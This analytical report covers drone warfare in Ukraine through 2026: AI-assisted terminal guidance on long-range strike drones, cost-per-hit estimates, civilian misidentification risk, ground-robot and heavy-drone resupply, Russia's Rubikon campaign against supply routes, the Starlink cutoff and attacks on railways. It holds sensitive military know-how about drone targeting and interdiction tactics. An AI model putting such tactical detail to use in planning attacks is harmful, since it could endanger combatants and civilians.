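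It is less clear whether the pilot always chooses the target. Rozouvan's defense source said that most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", which could mean that the software chose the targets or only that it tracked targets a person had chosen. Ukraine officially says that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. But the Hornet probably has the cameras and computing power to choose its own targets. If so, a software update could make it fully autonomous without any visible change to the aircraft.

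Older drones seldom had both the range to reach a distant highway and a way to find a moving truck on it. Those that had both but relied on an ordinary control link could lose contact with their pilots through jamming, and CEPA reports that Russia's jammers were still largely intact in the spring of 2026. The Hornet needs its pilot's link only until the software locks on. A small jammer mounted on a truck is strongest at close range, when the drone no longer needs its pilot. Shumlianskyi reports that this defeats most of the jammers Russia puts on vehicles.

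The Hornet succeeded partly because of its software and partly because Ukraine had weakened Russian air defenses. CEPA describes a long Ukrainian campaign that left much of the occupied territory almost undefended against air attack. Such a slow drone would have struggled much more against intact defenses, however well its software recognized trucks.

### How much software improves the hit rate

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent (Breaking Defense, 2025). Taken literally, those ranges imply that the success rate rose by a factor of 3.5 to 8.

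The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. Pilots' skill, the weather and local jamming could easily explain why the two baselines differ, and a fair test would have to compare drones with and without the software under the same conditions.

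The difference affects how much the software is worth. If a $500 FPV hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If software raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs about $670 before the price of the software, so an army could pay up to $2,000 more per drone without raising its cost per hit. If the ordinary FPV already hits 40 percent of the time, the software is worth less than $450 per drone.

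Pilots' accounts suggest the benefit is real in at least some conditions. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex said there was "absolutely no way" he could have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometers away without AI guidance. But terminal guidance can fail against an alert driver. Forces News describes a video in which a Russian truck dodges a Hornet at the last moment.

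### Shorter time from detection to strike

Kasapoğlu argues that AI is speeding up the whole cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and striking it. Few measured times are available, but shortening the flight to the target probably saves the most time. If a scout drone spots a truck and the nearest Hornet is 50 kilometers away, the Hornet needs about 27 minutes to arrive, long enough for the truck to get away. A Hornet already patrolling the road can strike within seconds of locking on, before the truck has moved more than a few hundred meters.

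Most of that saving comes from putting the camera and the warhead on the same aircraft, which any FPV does too. The software makes this work more than 100 kilometers behind the front, where the pilot may lose contact at any moment. It doesn't shorten the flight out, and a Hornet still needs at least 75 minutes to cover 150 kilometers, so the crew has to launch it long before they know which truck it will hit.

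### Battlefield data and its limits

Recognition software learns from labeled pictures, and Ukraine has an unusually large supply of them. On March 12, 2026, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that Ukrainian companies and foreign partners could train AI models on data from the war. The data includes millions of labeled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access for Training* (2026). Companies train their models on a government platform without direct access to the sensitive databases. Ukraine already uses the data in Delta, its forces' software for sharing a live picture of the battlefield, and Delta can now detect enemy equipment automatically.

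The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* announced that Britain signed an agreement on August 24 to become the first foreign partner with access. The first project it described uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fiber-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, and does not involve attack drones.

The data has to stay current because vehicles and terrain change. Russian crews weld cages onto tanks and add improvised armor or camouflage, and CEPA notes that software trained on older pictures may no longer recognize the result as a tank. Conversely, a decoy can attract a real drone if it looks enough like the pictures in the database. Snow, floods or destroyed buildings can make the ground look different from the stored map, which would make navigation by camera less reliable.

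Even when software is accurate, many of the vehicles it flags as military may be civilian if few vehicles on the road are military. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 50 of them are military. If the software correctly flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones, it will flag 45 military vehicles and about 48 civilian ones, so more than half of the flagged vehicles will be civilian. If 500 of the vehicles were military, only about 5 percent of those flagged would be civilian. Military and civilian vehicles share the roads in occupied Ukraine. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the occupation authorities restricted civilian trucks on a main road to Crimea in May 2026. The restriction probably raised the military share of traffic but did not make every remaining vehicle a lawful target.

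A pilot looking at the same blurry picture can also get it wrong, but he may know things the image doesn't show, such as whether the road is on a bus route or whether a unit has reported a convoy there.

### Human judgment over lethal force

An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the laws of war require human judgment to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain. If a drone selects its own target, it is harder to say whether the commander, the manufacturer or the programmer is responsible for a mistake. A drone without a link to an operator may also leave no video or operator's log for investigators.

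Official rules leave room for interpretation. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. But Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports that the country's Defense Ministry says AI helps mid-range drones identify targets during the final phase of flight. Both statements can be true only if the ban covers the decision to attack but not target recognition or steering.

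The United States has had a similar argument about its LUCAS drone. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the drone can complete its route when jammed and carry out a potentially lethal strike without human oversight. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who helped write the current version of Directive 3000.09, replied that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", because continuing under jamming is only a narrow function. Her argument is convincing if a person has chosen the target before launch, but it would not cover a drone that searches for its own target. Asked in Congress how LUCAS uses AI, the general in charge of the military's autonomous warfare group said he could answer only in a classified setting. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

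### Are people still the bottleneck?

CSIS argues that autonomy will be decisive. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and almost all of them depend on a link that the enemy can cut. A typical FPV strike also takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who approves the attack. An army that could do without the link and most of the crew could launch far more drones at once.

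Kasapoğlu emphasizes the role of people more. He finds that, with exceptions such as the V2U, AI mostly helps with navigation, recognition and the final approach while a person flies or supervises the drone. Ukraine pushed back the Russian fleet with sea drones that people piloted over satellite links, and it fielded them sooner than it could have developed and approved a fully autonomous boat.

How much labor autonomy could save depends on the type of drone. Ukraine's 10,000 Hornets in three months come to about 110 a day. If a pilot flew each one by hand for 90 minutes, about 20 pilots working eight-hour shifts could fly them all. A shortage of pilots therefore probably didn't hold the campaign back, and the software was mainly useful for completing attacks after the link failed.

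FPVs need far more people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. If 200,000 of those drones flew FPV missions that each occupied three to six people for an hour, the missions would require the equivalent of 2,500 to 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Terminal guidance alone would not reduce that number, because a pilot still has to fly each drone to its target. Saving people on that scale would require one crew to run several drones at once, and someone would still have to prepare each warhead.

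## How are soldiers supplied within reach of small drones?

Drone crews near the front, and the infantry ahead of them, need food, water, batteries and ammunition every day. Large trucks can bring these as far as a distribution point in the rear. From there, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), soldiers traditionally move the load into pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs. Each transfer reduces how much they can carry and gives Russian reconnaissance a pattern to spot.

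### How deep the kill zone is

Estimates of the kill zone's depth in the busier sectors mostly run from 15 to 30 kilometers. The Institute for the Study of War estimated 15 to 25 for May 2026. Denys Perch, who commands Ukraine's 107th Territorial Defense Brigade, gives 15 to 20 in Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now*, while DW's *Ukraine's kill zone, where drones hunt humans* (2026) gives up to 30. Elsewhere the zone can be as shallow as 5 kilometers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*. The danger falls off gradually with distance, so observers can easily differ by several kilometers on where the zone ends.

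CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* reported in January 2026 that vehicles moved with difficulty within 15 kilometers of the front, and that infantry marched 10 to 15 kilometers to their positions.

### On foot and by truck

In 2025, some Ukrainian infantry still rode most of the way to their positions. O'Grady and Korolchuk, in *Borscht from the sky*, describe four men whose pickup dropped them about 350 meters from their position, and they ran the rest. By August 2026, Perch's soldiers were walking the whole distance, and some of his positions took three days to reach. A mortar commander told CEPA that infantry were walking 30 kilometers, and mortar crews and drone operators 10 to 15. Soldiers presumably spend much of a three-day journey hiding and waiting.

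People on foot can't carry enough to supply such a position. If a soldier consumes 4 kilograms of food and water a day, a porter who walks three days in and three days out would consume 24 kilograms himself, about as much as he could carry on top of his weapon and armor. One of the four men in the pickup took a shovel, spare clothes, a dozen grenades, 500 rounds and a single bottle of water for what became a 38-day stay. He expected drones to bring the rest.

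Vehicles are faster but much easier to spot. Perch says a large armored vehicle draws dozens of drones, and he would rather leave his armored vehicles parked than put soldiers in them. A four-wheel-drive zigzagging at 120 kilometers per hour has the best chance of escaping, according to Al Jazeera's *Starving on the front lines*. At that speed it would cross 15 kilometers in under eight minutes, but few drivers risk going that fast over craters and mines. A soldier told Al Jazeera that his unit once lost four pickups in a day.

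Darkness gives limited cover because drones carry thermal cameras. Bad weather helps more, and infantry often wait for it before relieving each other. But vehicles can still be detected in fog. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes a Russian armored column advancing through fog near Kostyantynivka until a Ukrainian ground scout robot detects it and passes its position to FPV crews. If a unit drives only in fog, its food deliveries also depend on the weather.

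### By ground robot

A ground robot carries supplies forward from the last place a crewed vehicle can reach with tolerable risk. Soldiers load it there, and an operator steers it by video, often with help from a small reconnaissance drone. The Termit, which looks like a small tank without a turret, carries about 200 kilograms. Heavier models carry up to 500, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's robot army is exploding in size* (2026). Each robot costs $10,000 to $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal.

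Supply trips by ground robot are slow. The robots typically reach up to 15 kilometers per hour, and supply routes run 15 to 20 kilometers through the kill zone, so a trip takes at least an hour each way even at top speed without stops. Actual trips take longer. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a unit whose Termit robot made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or almost five hours per sortie.

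The operator needs a working video link for all that time. Manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of only 2 to 5 kilometers, so units now switch between radio, Starlink, fiber-optic cable and relay drones. If the picture fails, the robot may stop in a crater or on an exposed road. Software that can keep driving without the video link would help. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) describes one case of software driving the robots, but the account comes from the company that makes the system. Most robots described as autonomous still follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions.

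Loss rates for supply robots vary widely. Near Pokrovsk, a robot survived two sorties on average, according to The Insider. Ukraine's Azov Brigade delivers 20 to 25 tons a month by robot and loses more than 10 robots a month. At 200 kilograms per trip, it loses at least one robot every 10 to 12 trips. Another brigade told Tencore, the Termit's manufacturer, that it was losing two to five robots a day. The Termit that survived 18 sorties in a month was either lucky or on a quieter route.

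### By heavy drone

Ukraine's large multi-rotor bomber drones can carry supplies over the mines and mud. The best known, the Vampire, carries up to 15 kilograms over 20 kilometers, according to Militarnyi's *VAMPIRE Bomber Drone Becomes the Most Effective Weapon on the Front Line*. The larger Perun Max carries more than 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and half its missions are now supply runs, an engineer at its manufacturer told Business Insider (*Ukraine Turns Heavy Bombers Into Supply Drones for Dangerous Logistics*, 2026).

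Because the drone drops its cargo, soldiers wrap everything in plastic and tape and send grenades separately from their fuses. The crew usually flies at night and releases the package near the trench, and a soldier has to run out to collect it. This is dangerous because a Russian drone crew that sees the drop or the runner learns where the position is.

The Perun engineer says his drone is faster and harder to destroy than a ground robot. He has a product to sell, but a drone operator from the 59th Brigade similarly told CEPA that heavy drones are "the only viable way" to supply troops within 10 kilometers of the front.

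Russia is trying to stop these flights too. Perch says Russian crews launch interceptor drones as soon as they hear a bomber take off, so his crews vary their altitude. Russia's Rubikon unit claims to have downed 54 percent more multi-rotor drones in June than a year earlier. That count includes smaller drones, and Ukraine has been flying more supply missions, so the risk per flight may have risen by less than 54 percent.

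Russian troops have fewer heavy drones of their own and repair Ukrainian ones that crash. Militarnyi's *Russians Become Dependent on Repairing Captured Ukrainian VAMPIRE Bomber Drones* (2026) cites Russian reports that more than 20 captured drones are in use in the Kherson region alone.

### What a four-man position needs

Four soldiers need 20 kilograms of supplies a day if each uses 4 kilograms of food and water and 1 kilogram of batteries, ammunition, medicine and everything else. This rate is an assumption, but it is compatible with what one unit delivers. Its robots and Vampire drones carry up to 40 tons a week to five battalions of the 3rd Assault Brigade, enough for about 230 people per battalion at 5 kilograms per person a day.

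The number of trips depends on the load and on how often it gets through:

trips per day = daily need ÷ (load × share of loads that arrive)

Without losses, the position needs 1.3 Vampire flights a day. If a quarter of the loads fail to arrive, it needs 1.8. A Termit with the same failure rate would have to come about once a week.

The robot losses near Pokrovsk imply that roughly a quarter of loads fail to arrive. If a robot lasts two sorties on average, half of all sorties end in a loss. Some of those losses happen on the way home, after the robot has unloaded. If half do, three loads in four arrive, and each robot delivers an average of 300 kilograms in its lifetime. Supplying the position with 600 kilograms a month would then use up two robots, together worth $20,000 to $60,000. At Azov's loss rate, one robot could supply the position for about four months. An army short of soldiers can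 justify either cost.

Averages don't show the risk of a long interruption. In April 2026, photos circulated of four emaciated Ukrainian soldiers who had reportedly gone up to 17 days without food deliveries. Russian bombs had destroyed the bridges over the Oskil River behind them. Their brigade said that everything had to come by air and that the Russians were shooting down as many drones as they could. Interceptors that control the only route can stop flight after flight, so even 30 failures in a row are possible. Such a run would be practically impossible if each flight had a separate one-in-four chance of failing. A commander can also cause a long interruption by sending too few flights, and the army dismissed the commander in this case.

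### Why a massed attack needs far more

Defenders can live on so little partly because they spend much of their time hiding and watching. Attacking troops need more, so the table assumes 15 kilograms a day for each of them. It also assumes that a quarter of all loads are lost.

| Force | Daily need | Vampire flights per day | or Termit trips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 defenders | 20 kg | 1.8 | 0.13 |
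| 100 defenders | 500 kg | 44 | 3.3 |
| 300 attackers | 4,500 kg | 400 | 30 |

Perch's brigade flies more than 1,500 supply missions a month with heavy drones, or about 50 a day. Those flights could feed a hundred defenders, but the 300 attackers would need eight times as many. Using Termit robots to supply them instead would mean losing about 15 robots a day at the Pokrovsk loss rate.

These figures leave out vehicles and artillery. A 155-millimeter shell weighs about 45 kilograms, so a Termit can carry four. The 4,000 shells a day that Vershinin estimated for the Russian guns at Grozny would take 1,000 Termit trips instead of 50 truckloads. Guns stand well behind the infantry, but many are still inside a kill zone 20 kilometers deep.

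An attacker could build up stocks in advance. Three days' supplies for 300 people weigh 13.5 tons and would take 90 Termit trips, allowing for losses, which a well-equipped brigade could spread over a month. But troops leave these stocks behind when they advance. Small assault teams partly solve this problem by crossing open ground with minimal gear and having heavy drones bring their rucksacks once they are under trees. This method only works for a handful of people at a time, so it could not supply a column of armored vehicles.

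### How much robots carry in 2026

*Robots at work* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) counts supply and evacuation missions by ground robots, using records in the Delta software. The total rose every month, from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) gives 2,931 for November 2025, but this comes from a separate government count that may include other kinds of mission.

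Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping, because units earn points toward new equipment for documenting robot deliveries. But the number of units with robots also rose, from 67 in November to 230 in May, so most of the increase is probably real. CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth* gives a lower total for April, just over 7,000, which it attributes to Defense Minister Fedorov. The ministry recorded 11,028 that month, and the lower figure is closer to its January number.

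Ukraine's Third Army Corps moved 4,500 tons in 18,000 robot missions over a year, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. That averages 250 kilograms per mission, including missions that carried no cargo. If other units averaged the same load, Ukraine's robots moved about 6,300 tons in August, or 200 tons a day along the whole front. The two American corps in the 1991 Gulf War needed 70 times as much each day in ammunition alone. Ukraine's army fights very differently, but 200 tons a day is clearly enough for only a thinly held line.

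Claims about the robots' share of supply are harder to compare:

- A battalion commander said robots handled about 80 percent of the Third Army Corps' frontline supply, in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).
- The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment makes up to 90 percent of its deliveries by robot.
- A commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade said the robots' share fell from 80 percent in summer to about 50 percent as the weather worsened and robots ran short.
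- Nikolay Mitrokhin, a researcher at Bremen University, doubts that more than 10 percent of the whole army gets food from the air.

These figures can all be true. The high shares come from units with many robots and cover only the last stretch to forward positions. Mitrokhin's figure covers only air drops, and its denominator includes everyone in the rear. The Third Army Corps is also far from typical. Its deputy chief of staff said that half of all Ukraine's ground robots fight with it. His claim may be exaggerated, since the corps's 18,000 missions in a year equal less than a third of the national total for only November to May.

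### Evacuating the wounded

Wounded soldiers have to make the same journey in reverse, and carrying them out by stretcher exposes several more people. The Third Army Corps says its robots evacuated more than 600 wounded in its first year, or about one person for every 30 missions. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now do all its battlefield evacuations.

Evacuating wounded soldiers by robot is difficult. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, a robot drove about 12 kilometers each way to fetch a casualty, in a mission that took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost its link, but the soldier survived. Another badly wounded man waited 33 days behind Russian lines while six robots failed to reach him. The seventh, which had an armored capsule, hit a mine, drove another 37 kilometers on a damaged wheel, came under drone attack and brought him back alive.

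Other units consider robotic evacuation too risky. Azov uses robots to recover the dead but not the wounded, and operators call robotic evacuation "a dangerous adventure" because the machines are slow, can overturn and sometimes lose their signal. Losing a robot on a supply run costs $20,000, but losing one that is carrying a wounded soldier can also kill the soldier. A robot may be the worse option if a stretcher team could get through at night, but if any team would probably die, even a poor chance by robot is better.

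### Nets and other protection

Trucks and robots last longer if drones have trouble reaching them. Ukraine has hung nets over key roads to stop drones before they hit a vehicle. Proto Thema's *Care packages in the crossfire* (2026) describes parcels that travel by car and truck along these netted roads before soldiers hand them to ground robots and Vampire drone crews. The nets therefore let crewed vehicles go farther forward, but they don't cover the whole journey.

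Small Wars Journal (2025) calls nets "easily defeated and not sustainable" and favors smaller loads, some of them hidden along the way in advance. Business Insider also reports that Russian forces still find ways through the nets. Even a net that misses some drones can be useful, since it may force the attacker to use extra drones or time on each truck, but crews have to keep repairing it within reach of the same drones.

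Perch's brigade uses jammers, but he says it still has no counter to fiber-optic drones. Robots with machine guns now go ahead of some supply runs to shoot drones waiting beside the road. Armor adds weight, heat and cost to the robots, and Ukraine has mostly preferred lighter machines that it can replace quickly.

### Do robots only move the problem?

Wrecked robots litter the roads to Kostyantynivka. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces there prioritized attacks on Ukrainian supplies over combat operations in early 2026. The 59th Brigade operator who favors heavy drones calls ground robots "fairly unreliable". On this view, Ukraine has replaced its pickups with robots that also get destroyed, and the troops are no better supplied.

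Whether that matters depends on how fast Ukraine can replace the robots. President Zelensky's goal for 2026 is at least 50,000 ground robots. At August's pace, Ukraine would run about 300,000 supply and evacuation missions a year, so if all 50,000 did this work, each would have to last six missions on average. If robots across the whole front lasted only two sorties, as they did near Pokrovsk, 50,000 would be far too few, but they would be enough if robots lasted Azov's 10 to 12. Monthly missions more than tripled between January and August, which suggests that the average robot lasts long enough, or at least that deliveries have exceeded losses so far.

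Russia has had more trouble replacing soldiers with robots. Without Starlink, its robots often lose their signal in low ground. Some operators have to stay near the machine, which defeats much of its purpose. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone research center, says Russian commanders also hesitate to risk expensive robots. They may find it easier to risk a soldier.

Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses force Russia to use troops and armor for supply runs, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. However, the Ukrainian General Staff's total since 2022 is only 3,213. Some of the hits may not have destroyed the robot, but the gap is a reason to treat the 4,000 figure with care. Counts based on photos and videos are far lower, at 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian robots lost by April 1,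 2026. These counts must miss many losses, because a single brigade losing two to five robots a day would reach 207 within a few months.

It is also uncertain how much robots reduce losses among soldiers. In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent, but this is a projection, not a count of lives saved. Robots have also done much more to deliver supplies than to help relieve soldiers at the front, whose replacements usually still have to walk in.

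## How did Russia use drones against Ukrainian supply routes?

Rubikon, the Russian organization best known for hunting Ukrainian supply vehicles, develops drones, trains crews and sends them into battle. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov founded it in August 2024, and by the end of March 2025 it had about 1,450 people. According to *Inside Rubicon* (2026), a study by the American think tank FPRI, Rubikon's members earn far more than ordinary soldiers and get their drones straight from the manufacturers. They typically target Ukrainian supplies and drone crews, and strike farther behind the front than regular units do.

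### Kursk, early 2025

Rubikon had its first major success in Russia's Kursk Oblast, where Ukrainian troops had seized territory in August 2024 and depended on one main supply route. In early 2025, Rubikon crews attacked vehicles on that route with fiber-optic FPV drones. By the end of March, Russia had retaken nearly all the territory Ukraine had seized there.

Since at least July 2024, Russian crews had practiced by chasing civilians and their cars with FPVs in Kherson Oblast, where Ukraine had few jammers. The fiber-optic cables let Russia use the same tactics against military vehicles that carried jammers.

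Rob Lee, an analyst at FPRI, told RFE/RL that Rubikon was "a key reason" Russia retook the area. Many Russian and Ukrainian sources agree, but Kursk also suited the method because the Ukrainian force there depended on one main road and had no good detour.

### How Rubikon isolates a position

Russian drone crews patrolled Ukrainian supply roads and attacked whatever moved on them. They also landed fiber-optic drones beside the roads and left them there until a vehicle came close. Small charges were enough because the crews were trying to stop the traffic and didn't have to destroy the roads. The fullest account of this method is the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025).

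When trucks can no longer get through, Ukrainian units switch to heavy drones and ground robots, so Rubikon targets those too. Near Pokrovsk, it reportedly set up small radars to detect low-flying supply drones and sent fiber-optic FPVs to bring them down. Rubikon claimed more than 11,000 hits between January 1 and November 10, 2025, or about 35 a day. Drones and ground robots made up 37.7 percent of the claimed hits, more than any other type of target.

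Rubikon's other main target is Ukraine's drone crews. Ukraine has too few infantry to hold a continuous line and relies on drones to stop assaults before they arrive. Once Rubikon began looking for the crews, they had to work from deeper shelters and move after each launch. The infantry also spread out, which left gaps between positions.

Russian infantry, usually in groups of one to three, then slip through these gaps, hide behind the Ukrainian positions and wait for others to join them. If they reach the drone crews, the crews have to stop flying and fight with rifles, which makes it easier for more Russian infantry to get in.

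### Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole, summer and fall 2025

Pokrovsk was an important Ukrainian supply hub until about July 2025. That spring, Russia moved at least half of its Rubikon drone crews, around 40, there from Kursk. In May, Russian drones began hitting vehicles on the highway between Kramatorsk and Dobropillya, parts of which were 40 to 50 kilometers from the front. By mid-July, Ukrainian officials had restricted civilian traffic on the highway. Troops near Pokrovsk had to finish the journey to the front on foot, which delayed reinforcements.

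By late October, at least 250 Russian soldiers were inside the city. Bad weather helped them get in. A senior Ukrainian officer said 30 to 40 could enter at a time in rain or fog, but no more than 10 when Ukrainian drones could fly freely. Russia also used glide bombs (ordinary bombs fitted with wings and guidance) and Shahed drones against depots and fortified buildings that an FPV drone could barely damage.

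Drones were only part of Russia's effort to take Pokrovsk. Russia committed 170,000 to 220,000 troops to the area and took 21 months to advance the 39 kilometers from Avdiivka. It captured the city, but the front there has moved little since.

Events near Dobropillya, to the north, also show the method's limits. Russian infantry infiltrated deep into the area in August 2025, and several Rubikon detachments supported the offensive. Rubikon made it harder for Ukraine to move reinforcements, but Ukraine still brought in assault regiments, special forces and more drone units, and contained the advance.

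Russia spent months attacking highways, smaller roads and railway lines near Hulyaipole, in the south. The Ukrainian position deteriorated suddenly in mid-November, when Russian troops began advancing relatively fast.

### The E-50 highway, January 2026

In mid-January 2026, Russian drones began attacking traffic on the E-50 between Pavlohrad and Pokrovsk, a main road from central Ukraine to the eastern front. Many were Molniyas, cheap aircraft made partly of plywood and foam, which normally have a range of about 30 kilometers. Russia had extended their range with Starlink terminals.

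On January 30, Rubikon published a video of dozens of hits on and near the highway. The targets included trucks, fuel tankers, a bus and a moving locomotive.

The Institute for the Study of War says these strikes reached up to 100 kilometers behind the front, but that figure is better understood as the outer limit than as a typical distance. The highway hits for which the institute gives confirmed locations were 45 to 65 kilometers back, and Rubikon claimed distances of 26 to just over 70 kilometers. Another Starlink-equipped drone, the BM-35, reached Dnipro, nearly 100 kilometers from the front.

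Nobody has published a count of the trucks that got through. Rubikon's videos of its successes show that the highway had become dangerous, but not how much less cargo it carried.

### The Starlink cutoff

SpaceX started blocking Russian terminals on February 1, at Ukraine's request. By February 5 only terminals on a Ukrainian register worked, and OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, dates the cutoff to that day. Because Russia lost the service within days and against its will, comparing the weeks before and after should show how much satellite control had helped Russia.

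Russian drone surveillance and attacks fell by up to 15 percent after the Starlink cutoff, according to *Russian Drone Attacks Drop 15% Due To Starlink Cutoff* (Low, 2026), which reposted a Wall Street Journal report. The German foundation KAS estimated that drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective. The Russian drone unit Rubikon kept posting videos after February 4 but stopped giving detailed locations, which suggests that it had fewer distant strikes to show. Ukraine retook 201 square kilometers from February 11 to 15, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

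Several other things changed around the same time:

| Other change | When | What it may explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian counterattack in the south | Began by January 29 | Ground retaken; fewer Russian assaults |
| Russian government slows the Telegram messaging app | Before the cutoff | Worse coordination between Russian units |
| Ukraine hunts Russian drone crews | From August 2025 | Fewer and less skilled drone attacks |
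| Russia drops more glide bombs in the south | Reported by February 17 | Some of the fall in FPV strikes there |

Ukraine had planned the counterattack well before it knew that Russia would lose Starlink, so the cutoff can't be the only reason Ukraine retook those 201 square kilometers. Russian forces also gained ground at Kostyantynivka and Kupyansk in the week of the cutoff, according to OSW.

The estimate from KAS is surprising because most drones near the front use radio or fiber-optic cable and should have been unaffected by the loss of Starlink, but Russian units had also used Starlink to talk to each other and share video. A Ukrainian drone operator told BBC News that the Russians "lost their ability to control the field". Drone crews that had relied on Starlink also had to put up larger antennas, which made them easier to find and kill. Much of the effect near the front was therefore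 probably due to worse communications, and the loss of satellite control mattered most for strikes on moving vehicles far behind it.

Forecasts of how long this would last varied. A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to find an alternative in about six months, KAS expected it to take three to five years, and Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that both Starlink and Telegram could be replaced. Russia already had a partial substitute in mesh networks between Shaheds, but these require many Shaheds in the air at once, so they cost far more than putting a terminal on a plywood drone.

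### Did the campaign help Russia advance?

The Institute for the Study of War judged in November 2025 that the attacks on supplies had done more than any other factor to make the advance at Pokrovsk possible. In February 2026 it wrote more cautiously that they had "likely enabled" the advances there and near Hulyaipole.

There is good evidence that drone attacks on supply routes helped Russia advance. In both places, the attacks went on for months before the main advance. FPRI also reports that Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka blamed some of their losses of ground on Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, because they couldn't hold positions they could no longer resupply.

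It is much harder to show that the drones mattered more than anything else. Russia sends Rubikon, along with extra infantry and bombs, to the sectors where it most wants to advance. Russian troops would probably gain more ground there even if Rubikon achieved nothing, so comparing those sectors with quieter parts of the front would exaggerate its effect.

By May 2026, the institute had concluded that the campaign's effect on the ground began to fade in late 2025. The campaign could still have expanded dramatically in January, as the institute described, because drones can reach farther without helping the infantry more. Russia had attacked the roads around Pokrovsk for months before its troops entered the city in strength, but it had Starlink for less than three weeks of the E-50 campaign, probably too little time to starve the positions that the highway supplied.

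Ukraine's hunt for Rubikon crews was one cause of the decline. KAS reports that Ukrainian hackers broke into Russian soldiers' accounts and watched drone control systems for six months, which helped Ukraine find and strike Rubikon.

Rubikon's rapid growth also caused problems. It had about 5,000 people by the spring of 2026, and the planned size of a standard detachment had risen from 149 to 474. To grow this fast, it lowered its standards and took drone teams from regular brigades, which weakened those brigades. About 600 people also left with its former commander for a rival drone brigade.

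FPRI notes that Rubikon was still hitting more targets each month as it grew, so the number of hits is a poor measure of how much the campaign helped Russian infantry. FPRI finds that Rubikon made life harder for Ukrainian brigades without enabling a Russian breakthrough. That finding fits the institute's later judgment better than its first.

### Railways

The railway campaign has lasted longer and shows fewer signs of slowing. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Oleksiy Kuleba, said in mid-November 2025 that Russia had struck railway infrastructure 800 times since January and that the rate had tripled since July. That is an average of 2.5 strikes a day. *Ukraine*, a DW report (Jaiswal, 2026), gives nearly 1,200 hits for all of 2025 and nearly 1,000 more by early May 2026. If these counts use the same method, the rate rose to almost nine a day in the last weeks of 2025 and stayed at about eight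 through the spring.

Russia was still attacking the railway about eight times a day in early August, when UNN's *Россия за 5 дней 41 раз атаковала железную дорогу, повреждены 11 локомотивов* (2026) reported 41 attacks in five days. The loss of Starlink therefore doesn't seem to have slowed the campaign much. Shaheds can hit stations and substations without it, and their operators can use other links to attack trains.

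Russia increasingly targets locomotives. In 2025 it began fitting some Shaheds with cameras and radio modems, which let an operator steer one into a moving train up to 200 kilometers inside Ukraine. Oleksandr Pertsovskyi, who runs the state railway, said in Ukrinform's *Russian drones target locomotives and electrical substations* that Russia used to have too few Shaheds to use one on a single locomotive, but now produces enough to do so. Locomotives are slow and follow predictable routes, and they are harder to replace than a length of track.

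Russia destroyed or damaged more than 200 locomotives between January and early July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says Russia damaged more than 200 railway locomotives in 2026* (2026). In September, a Ukrainian news site summarizing a Politico report wrote that Russia was destroying 37 to 40 a month (Zhuravlov, 2026, *Знищує по 40 локомотивів на місяць*). The July total gives a similar monthly rate for destroyed and damaged locomotives combined, so the September figure probably includes many that Ukraine can repair.

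The effect on military supply is less clear. Pertsovskyi said in September 2025 that he saw no particular focus on military cargo and that Russia mainly wanted to frighten passengers and harm the economy. Kuleba said one of Russia's aims was to cut off the regions near the front. In November 2025, the railway suspended service to Slovyansk and Kramatorsk, the main cities of Ukraine's defensive line in Donetsk Oblast. If trains stop 45 kilometers short of a city, each round trip by truck requires an extra hour and a quarter, at the speed Vershinin assumed, on roads that drones patrol.

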